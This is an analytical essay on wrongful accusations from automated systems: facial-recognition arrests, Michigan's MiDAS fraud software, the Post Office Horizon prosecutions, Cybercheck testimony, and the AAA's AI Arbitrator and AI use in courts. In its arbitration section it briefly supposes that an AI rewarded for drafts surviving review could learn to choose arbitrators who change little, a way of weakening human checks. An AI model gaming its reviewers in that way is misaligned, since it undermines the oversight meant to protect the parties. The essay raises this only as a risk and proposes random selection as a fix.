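If the thief is in the database and the program finds the right photograph, that photograph is one of 101 matches, so each match has about a 1% chance of being correct before anyone looks at other evidence. If the thief is not in the database, every match is wrong. A program with a tenth of the error rate would still match ten innocent people.

Michigan's state police use a face recognition system that returns a ranked list of photographs. In the ACLU's *The videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2024), the examiner who ran the search in the Detroit case testified that each of two algorithms returns either 243 photographs or none. Old driving licence photographs stay in the database beside current ones, so the right person could appear more than once, but nearly all the photographs on a list must show other people. The examiner works down the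 list comparing features such as eyelids, nostrils and ears, usually stopping after about 25 photographs if the image being searched is sharp and about 150 if it is poor.

### Robert Williams and the stolen watches

In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The police did nothing for five months, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed for Robert Williams. A detective then had the state police search for a match to a still from the store's video, in which the thief's face was dark, blurred and turned away.

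Coulson received two lists of 243 photographs, and a third search, of the FBI's database, returned nothing. Williams was ninth on one list and absent from the other. When asked, Coulson said she did "nothing" with the information that one algorithm had not found him. No rule required her to act on it. She compared features, found enough similarities and named Williams as a lead. A colleague agreed after seeing only the finished report, not the lists. Nobody from the Detroit police contacted Coulson afterwards.

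The report stated in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and not probable cause, the reasonable grounds police need for an arrest. The next detective on the case put Williams's current licence photograph in a lineup with five others. A salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but the store did not want to make its employees appear in court, so the detective showed the lineup to a loss-prevention contractor who had only watched the video. The contractor already knew that face recognition had produced a match, and she held a still from the video beside the photographs while choosing.

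According to the complaint, the magistrate who issued the arrest warrant learned little of this.

| What had happened | What the warrant request reported |
|---|---|
| The state police searched for a dark, blurred face, partly hidden by a cap | Police had sent "video and stills" for facial recognition |
| One algorithm ranked Williams's expired licence photograph ninth | Facial recognition had returned "a hit" |
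| A contractor who had never seen the thief in person compared a still with six photographs | The contractor had identified Williams from six photographs |

Police arrested Williams on his driveway in January 2020, in front of his wife and two small daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the still, Williams held it beside his face, and they saw that he was not the man in it. They told him they had no authority to release him, so he spent roughly eight more hours in a cell. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks later but reserved the right to bring it again.

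The complaint gives one side's account, and the city settled without admitting liability. But the state's examiner gave the details of the search under oath, and Detroit's police chief at the time publicly called the detective's work "clearly sloppy". An ordinary inquiry would probably have cleared Williams. He was driving home from work outside Detroit during the theft, and police had a licence plate from other thefts they linked to the same thief, which had no connection to Williams. As far as the file shows, nobody made money from accusing him, but the accusation let a detective finish a stalled case without finding new evidence.

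### Why the lineup added so little

A lineup is not independent evidence when a program selected the suspect for resembling the thief. Suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time, and pick an innocent one 10% of the time if he resembles the thief no more than the other people in the lineup do. A pick then has a likelihood ratio of 6. If witnesses pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.2.

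For one of the 101 matches above, the first kind of lineup would raise the probability of guilt from 1% to about 6%, and the second would barely change it. The examiner's comparison of features may raise it further, but Coulson gave no error rate for that step in her testimony. She writes up a comparison only if it produces a lead, so no one could calculate an error rate from the records. In Williams's case, even the figure of 1.2 may be too high, because the contractor repeated the comparison that the program and the examiner had already made between a poor still and a licence photograph.

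The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls such a lineup "rigged". Under the agreement, Detroit police may not hold a lineup based on a face-recognition lead alone, or seek a warrant based only on a lead and a lineup. They need other reliable evidence, such as phone location data or DNA. A lineup may not reuse the photograph the program found, and officers may not tell the witness about the search.

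The full terms are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). Reports of a lead must now warn that any result "will always be false" if the suspect has no photograph in the database. They must also list how many other photographs of the same person the database holds, so a detective can ask why the program found an expired licence and not the current one. Police must give these reports to prosecutors if they file charges, so the defence may see them too. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028. ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* reports that the city also paid Williams $300,000.

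These rules are sensible, and the requirement for outside evidence matters most. The old warning was accurate and prominent, but it let officers decide what counted as further investigation. Police had received a similar warning in most of the known wrongful arrests, according to a letter from the ACLU of Maryland.

### Fifteen known arrests

The settlement binds only Detroit. Two months after the court approved it, police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's more than 300 miles from his home. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) accuses police of letting an AI system "stand in for an investigation". The system had suggested Dillon as a match from grainy video, and a restaurant employee then picked him from a lineup.

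According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), police did not tell the court that an employee had called the suspect a regular customer, or that licence-plate cameras had not recorded Dillon's car near the restaurant. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. These allegations have not yet been tested in court, but they describe almost the same sequence of events as in Detroit.

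By June 2026, the ACLU had counted 15 known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in ten US states. In September, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) described a woman who had spent six months in jail and was suing over North Dakota police's reliance on a match. In October, *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) criticised police there for treating possible matches as probable cause. The ACLU's June list already included arrests in Florida and by North Dakota police, so the later reports may not all describe additional cases.

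Some claims are also disputed. Michigan Public (2025) reported on a Detroit woman who blamed face recognition for her arrest. The police said they had never run her photograph and had found her through a licence plate. An outsider can hardly tell which account is right unless police must disclose their searches.

One well-documented case proves that such a chain of errors is possible, and fifteen cases with similar steps suggest that the errors aren't limited to one careless detective, although a detective named in Williams's lawsuit was also a defendant in one of the others. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit* describes police jailing a 27-year-old man for more than two days after a search using a distorted still from a phone video.

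We cannot tell from the 15 cases how often the chain occurs. If one wrongful arrest in ten becomes public, there have been about 150, and if one in a hundred does, about 1,500. Calculating a rate also requires the total number of arrests that followed a search, which few American police forces publish. Without that total, we cannot judge the method, because a hundred wrongful arrests would be damning out of 200 but might compare well with eyewitness errors out of 100,000.

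Many cases probably stay hidden. Someone whom police release after a night in jail may never learn that a program was involved. The Detroit woman's lawyer told Michigan Public that people are so happy to be let go that they overlook the violation of their rights. An innocent person may also plead guilty to a minor charge to get out of jail, and the match is then recorded as correct. Close resemblance can hide errors too. Williams could clear himself by holding a picture next to his face, but a closer lookalike could not have done so, and this will happen more often as the program gets better at finding lookalikes.

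An audit can find errors that no one has challenged. Detroit agreed to check every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which a face-recognition lead was followed by an arrest or a warrant, and to tell prosecutors about any case that lacked independent evidence. The audit could show how often officers skipped the investigation, but not how many of the people were innocent, because someone arrested on weak evidence may still be guilty.

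### Michigan's accusations of unemployment fraud

Michigan has come closer to a full count, for a different system. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, software that looked for fraud by comparing benefit claims with what employers had reported. Until August 2015, MiDAS could also decide without human involvement that someone had committed fraud.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court recounted claimants' allegation that "income spreading" was one source of false accusations. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the claimants said the software divided the total evenly across the weeks. Suppose a woman earns 7,800 dollars in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims 300 dollars a week in benefits for the other seven. The software would assign her wages of 600 dollars for every week, so she would appear to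 have been working while she claimed to be unemployed.

MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire about, in effect, whether they had lied. It often went to an online account that people had little reason to open once they stopped receiving benefits. If no answer arrived within ten days, the software recorded a finding of fraud, even though fraud legally requires intent and failing to reply is poor evidence of intent.

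Michigan demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount. The woman in the example would owe $2,100 in benefits and $8,400 in penalties, before interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Penalties went into a fund that helped pay for the agency's administration, so the agency, like the ticketing operator discussed earlier, had a financial interest in accusations that nobody answered.

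A person reading the file should have caught these errors, or at least the accused should have received notice before the penalty. The errors came out as claimants appealed and lawyers noticed the pattern, and a federal lawsuit followed in 2015. The state then reviewed 22,427 of the fully automatic findings and concluded that 20,965, or 93%, did not involve fraud. Where staff had taken some part in the decision, about 44% of the findings were wrong, so human involvement apparently helped but still left accusations far from reliable.

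The 93% figure is a share of the accusations, not a false positive rate, but it is much more informative than a list of lawsuits because the review covered people who had never complained. If the reviewers had looked only at successful appeals, most of the 20,965 cases would probably have stayed recorded as confirmed fraud.

People who lost money then spent years establishing that they could sue. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages for violations of their due process rights under the state constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year, seven years after it stopped the automatic decisions.

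### The Post Office and the presumption about computers

From 1999 the British Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters run many of these branches. If Horizon showed a cash shortfall, the Post Office told the subpostmaster to make up the difference. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters itself for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015 British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon. The Post Office had prosecuted around 700 of them.

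A system can be right nearly all the time and still produce many false shortfalls. Suppose 14,000 branches balance their Horizon accounts every week and a bug creates a false shortfall in one balance out of 100,000. That comes to about seven a year, or more than 100 over 15 years. A court trying one of those cases needs to know how often a shortfall like this one comes from theft and how often from a bug. Hearing that Horizon is right 99.999% of the time is little help with that. Real bugs also affect the same branches repeatedly, so one subpostmaster may appear to have stolen again and again.

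A change in English law made that question hard to raise. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this requirement burdensome and reasoned that most computer errors are either obvious or due to bad input. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and courts went back to presuming that computers work. Defendants could in principle challenge that presumption with evidence, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's faults.

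Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, did challenge the system at her 2010 trial over a shortfall of about £75,000. Shortly before the trial, Fujitsu and Post Office staff had discussed a bug that could make branch balances wrong, but the defence did not hear of it. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

Disclosure of known faults should have stopped such prosecutions, but it depended on the Post Office, which was the alleged victim, the investigator, the prosecutor and the recipient of any money recovered. Many subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting in the hope of avoiding a theft charge and prison, and their pleas made Horizon look more reliable.

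In 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that its main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had failed to disclose bugs in the Horizon accounting system. The public learned the scale of the problem only after 555 claimants, most of them subpostmasters, paid for their own civil action. In *Bates v Post Office (No 6)* (2019), the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that the early version of Horizon was not remotely robust. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), holding that the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose had made the prosecutions an abuse of process. In May 2024 Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions without waiting for individual appeals. This was probably the only way to reach people who had pleaded guilty, moved away or given up, though it may also have cleared a few who had stolen money.

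The presumption that computers work correctly remained in force after the convictions were overturned. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether the presumption was still suitable for criminal trials, and accepted submissions until April. The call did not itself change the law. Restoring section 69 would let defendants demand proof about every text message and till receipt, which the Law Commission had wanted to avoid. A narrower rule could keep the presumption for routine records and lift it when a system's output is the main evidence that a crime took place. The prosecution would then have to disclose the fault log and show that no known bug explains the result. This would have helped Misra more than a right to inspect millions of lines of code.

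### Cybercheck's claims under oath

Cybercheck, a tool that the Canadian company Global Intelligence sold to American police, kept far fewer records than Horizon, whose records investigators could still examine years later. The company claimed that Cybercheck searched publicly available online data, built a "cyber profile" of a suspect and could place the suspect's devices at a crime scene at a particular time. This appealed to prosecutors in murder cases with few witnesses.

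Cybercheck's founder, Adam Mosher, testified that the tool was more than 90% accurate and that it did not retain the data behind its findings. Without that data, no expert could retrace how it had reached a particular result. In one trial in Akron, Ohio, Mosher also testified that he had appeared as an expert witness in Canadian cases. NBC News reported in 2024 that Canadian prosecutors said this had not happened, and that a defence lawyer had accused Mosher of lying under oath.

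The same year, WIRED described two Cybercheck reports from another Akron murder case. The first placed the suspect near the scene 18 days after the killing. The second gave the same location, time of day and accuracy figure, but changed the date to the day of the killing. A typing error might explain the difference, but in that case the first report gave its accuracy figure for a wrong date, which somebody had to correct by hand.

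Courts disagreed about whether to admit Cybercheck reports. An Ohio judge excluded one when Mosher would not disclose how the software worked, and a New York judge excluded another because prosecutors had not shown that the method was reliable or generally accepted. In other Akron trials, juries heard the evidence and convicted. Unlike the records about Williams and Misra, these do not establish that the defendants were innocent, because prosecutors also had other evidence. They show that a jury can hear a claimed accuracy rate that no test supports, and that the outcome may depend on whether a defence lawyer calls Canada to check a witness's claims.

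The missing test would have been fairly simple. A police force could have asked volunteers to carry their phones along recorded routes for a week, given the company their names, and compared the company's answers with the routes.

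## Institutions that let AI draft decisions, and whether the public accepts them

None of the people in these cases had agreed to let a computer system judge them, but businesses must agree before they use the AI Arbitrator. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit, introduced it in November 2025. In arbitration, the parties take a dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a court, and the result is usually binding. The AI Arbitrator uses OpenAI's models to read the documents in a case and draft the decision, called an award, which a human arbitrator then signs.

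At first the AAA offered the system only for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents alone, such as a contractor's claim for unpaid work. These cases have no live witnesses, so the system does not have to judge whether a witness is lying under questioning.

### From filing to signature

The table shows how a case proceeds under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), with further details from the association's *AI Arbitrator* page.

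| Stage | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Nothing | The claimant files and pays $2,500, and the other side has ten working days to agree |
| Submissions | Summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities | The parties correct the summaries |
| Case summary | Writes a timeline and sets out the key issues | The parties comment |
| Appointment | Picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster | A party may object to the choice |
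| Analysis | Analyses each key issue | The arbitrator edits the issues and comments on the analysis |
| Award | Drafts an award with brief reasons | The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites it, and signs |

If the other side refuses, the AAA refunds the $2,500, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if the contract provides for it. The parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award. After the final award, they can ask the arbitrator to correct a typing or arithmetic mistake, but not to reconsider the decision.

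The American Arbitration Association (AAA) describes the AI's role in more than one way. Its web page calls the AI mainly an analytical and summarising tool, but parties who accept the rules consent to have it "make a preliminary decision". In the AAA's *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, an interviewer suggested to Bridget McCormack, then the AAA's chief executive, that AI essentially resolves these disputes. She agreed but added that a human is in the loop throughout. Which description is more accurate depends on how often arbitrators change the draft.

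Two of the rules could discourage arbitrators from changing the AI's draft. The claimant pays a flat $2,500, which covers both the AAA's fees and the arbitrator's pay, however long the arbitrator spends on the file. The award is also due within five working days of the parties' deadline for comments. A third rule lets the AI choose the arbitrator who will check its work. This is harmless if it chooses at random or by expertise, but an AI rewarded for drafts that survive review would learn to pick arbitrators who change little. Nothing suggests that the AAA rewards its system this way, and choosing arbitrators at random would remove the risk.

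### The promised savings

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises that its AI arbitrator delivers awards 20–25% faster and at 35–45% lower cost than in comparable cases. These figures began as forecasts, since the AAA published similar ones in October 2025, before the launch. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributed them to early testing. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued its first award by March 2026, partly because both parties have to consent.

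The advertised savings also do not fit well with the AAA's other estimates. *All rise for JudgeGPT* (Feiner, 2026) reports that such cases usually take 60 to 75 days and that the AAA expected the AI Arbitrator to need 30 to 45. That would cut the time by 40–50%, about twice the advertised reduction. Under the February 2026 rules, the claimant's submission, the other side's answer and the claimant's reply may take ten working days each. If everyone uses the full time, six weeks pass before the parties comment on the case summary and the arbitrator's five days begin. A faster draft does not shorten the time the parties take, which makes up much of an arbitration's length.

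The AAA has since opened the system to commercial disputes, still limited to two-party cases decided on documents alone. It has also released a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding prediction of how a dispute might end. McCormack has left to run the judiciary business of the AI company Clio, according to Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion*. The AAA's page for the AI Arbitrator lists five prizes and a nomination, but not the number of cases the system has completed.

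### What the AAA has said about accuracy

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) trained the system on more than 1,500 of its construction awards and on examples labelled by experts, according to its *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). Two construction lawyers writing in Law360 (2025) put the number at about 1,400. Didia, the AAA's head of technology, adds in the slides *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026) that the AAA tested the system on completed cases before launch and that its benchmark is "human parity", not perfection. The AAA also told Feiner that a human arbitrator is about as likely to disagree with another human as with the AI.

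A court applying Rule 702 would ask what the error rate was, how many test cases there were, and whether the AAA kept those cases out of the training data. Neither the announcement nor the slides include any of this information.

Human parity is a fair standard, since nobody expects a human arbitrator to be perfect, but the rate of disagreement is a poor measure of it because it doesn't show whether the disagreements favour one side. Suppose two human arbitrators decide the same 100 cases and disagree in 20, with each favouring the contractor in ten of those. An AI might also disagree with the first arbitrator in 20 cases but favour the contractor in every one. Building owners would then have good reason to avoid the AI, even though the rate is the same. To make this bias detectable, the AAA would have to publish which side the AI favoured in the cases where it disagreed with the humans.

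According to Didia's slides, the AAA also monitors accuracy through the changes arbitrators make to the drafts. Few changes could mean the drafts are good or that arbitrators sign them without much checking. Random retrials, like those suggested earlier for courts, would give the AAA a much better measure.

### Public courts that leave the decision to judges

Governments have been more careful to promise that judges will decide, because defendants usually cannot refuse a court the way parties can refuse the AI Arbitrator.

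In July 2026 the Abu Dhabi Judicial Department announced an AI platform covering cases from start to finish. The state news agency's text, published in Aletihad as *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department to implement world's first AI judicial platform* (2026), says the platform will support judicial decision-making under full human supervision and validation. CDO Magazine reports that final judgments remain exclusively with judges. The law firm HSF Kramer treats 28 July as the launch, but Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi to launch world’s first AI Judicial Platform* puts the start of the first phase in September, with the rest to follow over 18 months.

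The promise that humans will make the decisions seems to rest more on policy than on legislation. AI Justice Atlas (2026), an Oxford University survey of AI in criminal justice, found that in March 2026 the United Arab Emirates had no law or regulation on AI in criminal proceedings. The country had non-binding guidelines under which humans should make the final decision, and its ordinary rules of criminal procedure still applied.

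In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued official opinions on judicial AI, which state that AI may not replace judges, that its output is only for reference, and that judges remain responsible for their rulings. The court also encouraged the development of software that warns when a ruling departs from those in similar cases. Such warnings would quickly expose a gap like the one between the two American asylum judges.

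A warning from software can influence a judge even when the judge is formally free to ignore it. Suppose a system flags the most unusual tenth of burglary sentences every year, and judges move those sentences towards the average to avoid questions from their superiors. The next year's sentences will be less spread out, so the system will flag some that it would have passed before. Over the years judges would lose the freedom to treat an exceptional burglary as exceptional, even though the software had never decided a case. If the average sentence was too harsh at the start, it would stay that way.

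The Kerala High Court in India set stricter limits in its July 2025 policy for the state's district courts. Judges and staff may use approved tools for limited tasks, but may not use AI to reach findings, grant relief or decide a case. Courts must also record each use and how a person checked the result. The ban on AI findings would rule out the AI Arbitrator's central step, because a preliminary decision is already a finding.

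Without such records, a court could hardly tell how often its judges ask an AI for something close to a decision, as some judges in Pakistan did with JudgeGPT.

### Immunity for a judge accused of delegating

In *Phillips v. Parlade* (2026), a litigant named Phillips sued a state judge in a federal court in Nevada. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports that Phillips alleged the judge had handed over the whole decision to AI and used no human judgment. American judges are generally immune from damages claims, even for mistakes or malice. Phillips argued that an order made this way was not the act of a judge and fell outside the judge's jurisdiction, which would remove the immunity.

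Judge Gloria Navarro rejected both arguments. American courts decide whether an act is judicial by asking whether it is a normal part of a judge's job, took place in chambers, and concerned a case before the judge, and whether the judge was acting in an official capacity. Ruling on a pending case clearly qualifies. Navarro did not decide whether the judge had used AI, or whether the law would have allowed it.

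The result is defensible because, if an allegation of AI use were enough to remove immunity, any losing litigant could make one, and judges would spend their time defending lawsuits instead of hearing cases. But a judge who signs an unread draft saves hours of work and does not risk having to pay damages, so the incentive to check drafts has to come from appeals, professional discipline or, in many American states, elections.

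Those checks work only if somebody finds out. Feiner reports that at least two federal judges had to apologise in 2025 after issuing orders with facts that generative AI had made up. Anyone who looked up the facts could have caught those mistakes, but doing so would not expose a wrong decision with accurate citations. A duty to record the use of AI, like Kerala's, would therefore probably do more for accountability than a right to sue.

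A party who loses an AI-led arbitration has even fewer options. Under the AAA's rules, neither the AAA nor the arbitrator is liable for anything connected with the case, and the parties agree not to call either to testify about it. An American court can set aside an award on narrow grounds such as bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, but usually not because the arbitrator misread the contract. *International Arbitration*, from the law firm Akin, warns that a party might argue that the tribunal exceeded its powers by relying on AI. The lawyers in Law360 expect disputes over whether the human arbitrator exercised independent judgment.

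The losing party would have difficulty proving that the human did not, because it has never seen the draft, cannot question the arbitrator, and can obtain only the documents that the AAA does not consider privileged or confidential. The AAA could largely solve this by giving both sides the draft along with the signed award.

### Reasons of its own

These disputes reflect a disagreement about what a court owes the person who loses. On one view, it owes them its own reasons, so that the justification comes from the person who has the power to decide and must answer for the decision. Giving reasons also helps appeal courts and tests the judge's own thinking. A judge who starts from a finished draft skips that test, and may be defending a conclusion that no person reached independently.

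Defenders of AI drafting reply that reasons become a judge's own when the judge adopts them. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the AAA® AI Arbitrator*, from June 2026, takes this position. The AI prepares a draft, and the human reviews it, makes any appropriate changes and stays responsible for the award. Judges have long signed opinions their clerks drafted. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), a trial judge had copied 321 of 368 paragraphs from one side's written argument. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying alone did not invalidate the judgment. A challenger had to show that a reasonable person would conclude the judge had not considered the issues independently.

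A Canadian court has since set aside an arbitral award for relying too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes the decision as apparently novel and raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance without glaring errors such as invented citations.

The reply seems right in principle. It also lessens the worry that a language model's written reasons may omit what produced its answer. If a judge has checked the file and is convinced by the reasons, it matters less how the model arrived at them. But the judge's adoption of a draft is a safeguard only if the judge would have rejected a bad one. A clerk's draft carries some protection because the judge can ask what the clerk found difficult, and clerks know this. A court using a model could come closer to that protection by having it draft the best decision for each side without recommending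 either, so that the judge has to choose before signing. This would use up some of the time saved, but the judge would still have less to write.

The case for full reasons is weaker in arbitration, where many awards include none. Horton (2024) argues that most objections to AI judges therefore do not apply to AI arbitrators. Unexplained AI decisions might violate due process in a court, but arbitration is already private and opaque, so the AI Arbitrator's brief reasons may be an improvement for some parties. Horton is more concerned that companies and arbitration providers may later remove the human from some kinds of cases. A business can also write consent into a contract before any dispute exists, and a small subcontractor may have little choice but to sign.

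### Surveys on the fairness of AI judges

If people thought an AI judge was as fair as a human one, the objection about reasons would have less political force. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments on whether they do. (This is Benjamin Chen, not the co-author of the deterrence model.) Participants rated the procedural fairness of hypothetical legal proceedings, which varied in whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether the party had a hearing, and whether the decision was understandable.

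Participants rated proceedings before human judges as fairer than those before AI judges. A hearing and an understandable decision both raised the ratings of AI judges, and the researchers concluded that these features could reduce the gap and perhaps eliminate it. They called this "algorithmic offsetting", which Feiner explains as adding things that current procedures may lack. An AI that hears both sides of a parking dispute might therefore seem about as fair as an official who decides it from documents alone. This would not mean that people consider AI and human judges equally fair when both hold a hearing.

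The gap came more from doubts about an AI judge's accuracy and thoroughness than from a feeling that it could not understand the litigant. This is encouraging for supporters of AI judges, because evidence can reduce doubts about accuracy. Publishing an error rate might increase acceptance as much as holding a hearing. But participants had nothing at stake, and the study came out before most people had used a chatbot, so opinions may have shifted in either direction since.

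*Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues, 2023) found a similar preference. Participants recognised that an algorithmic judge would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted human judges more and were more willing to go to court before one. Trust in the algorithm was especially low when a case was emotionally complicated, but not when it was technically difficult. This supports the AAA's decision to start with construction contracts, and suggests that a custody dispute would be a bad place to try the same system, however accurate it is.

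The more recent *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), a survey by the American Arbitration Association and the legal research company Jus Mundi, found that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who do not. This comparison does not establish that trust grows with experience, as the title claims. Experience may increase trust, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to use it, and those who had a bad experience may have stopped. Asking the same people before and after they started using AI would help to separate these explanations. The association also has an interest in the result because it sells an AI service.

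McCormack told Feiner that parties like feeling heard by the AI Arbitrator, which asks them to confirm that it has understood their case. This is plausible and fits the earlier experiments. But Feiner's article appeared in January 2026, and the system still had not issued an award by March, so none of the satisfied parties could have lost a case through it. Losers' opinions matter most here because winners seldom complain about a judge.

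### What acceptance can and cannot establish

Being allowed to speak can make people see a procedure as fairer, even when what they say can't affect the result. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) gave students a task and let some of them comment on the target they had to meet, either before the experimenter set it or afterwards, when it was too late to change. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those who never spoke. A developer could therefore raise a system's fairness ratings by adding a comment box that the program ignores. People can also continue to accept a system that makes serious errors, as British courts did when they went on trusting the Post Office's Horizon accounting software.

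Acceptance matters because it may affect whether people obey the law. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People who regarded legal authorities as legitimate reported breaking the law less often, and those who felt fairly treated were more likely to see the authorities as legitimate. This evidence is limited because people reported their own behaviour, and those who respect the law may also be more inclined to see its officials as fair. Nagin and Telep's review of later research, *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017), found little evidence that treating people more fairly causes them to obey the law.

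If the effect is real, it adds a term to Chen and Sigstad's model, because a sense of obligation works like an added penalty for offending. In the earlier example, offending raised the expected penalty by 57. Suppose a person's respect for the courts adds another 15, so that only a gain above 72 would tempt them. If the courts switched to a system that people considered unfair and the 15 fell to 5, anyone with a gain between 62 and 72 would begin to offend, although the risk of punishment had not changed. An accurate but distrusted court could therefore deter less than a slightly less accurate one that people respect. A trusted court that convicts the wrong people may keep order until the public learns of the errors, but the people it convicts suffer in the meantime.

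Arbitration offers a way to measure acceptance by what people do, because a losing party can pay voluntarily or wait for the winner to get a court judgment on the award. The American Arbitration Association could compare how often losers pay without a court order after AI-led and ordinary arbitrations. Parties who agree to an AI arbitrator may be unusually cooperative, so a fair comparison would take disputes in which both parties had accepted either method and assign each one to a method at random.
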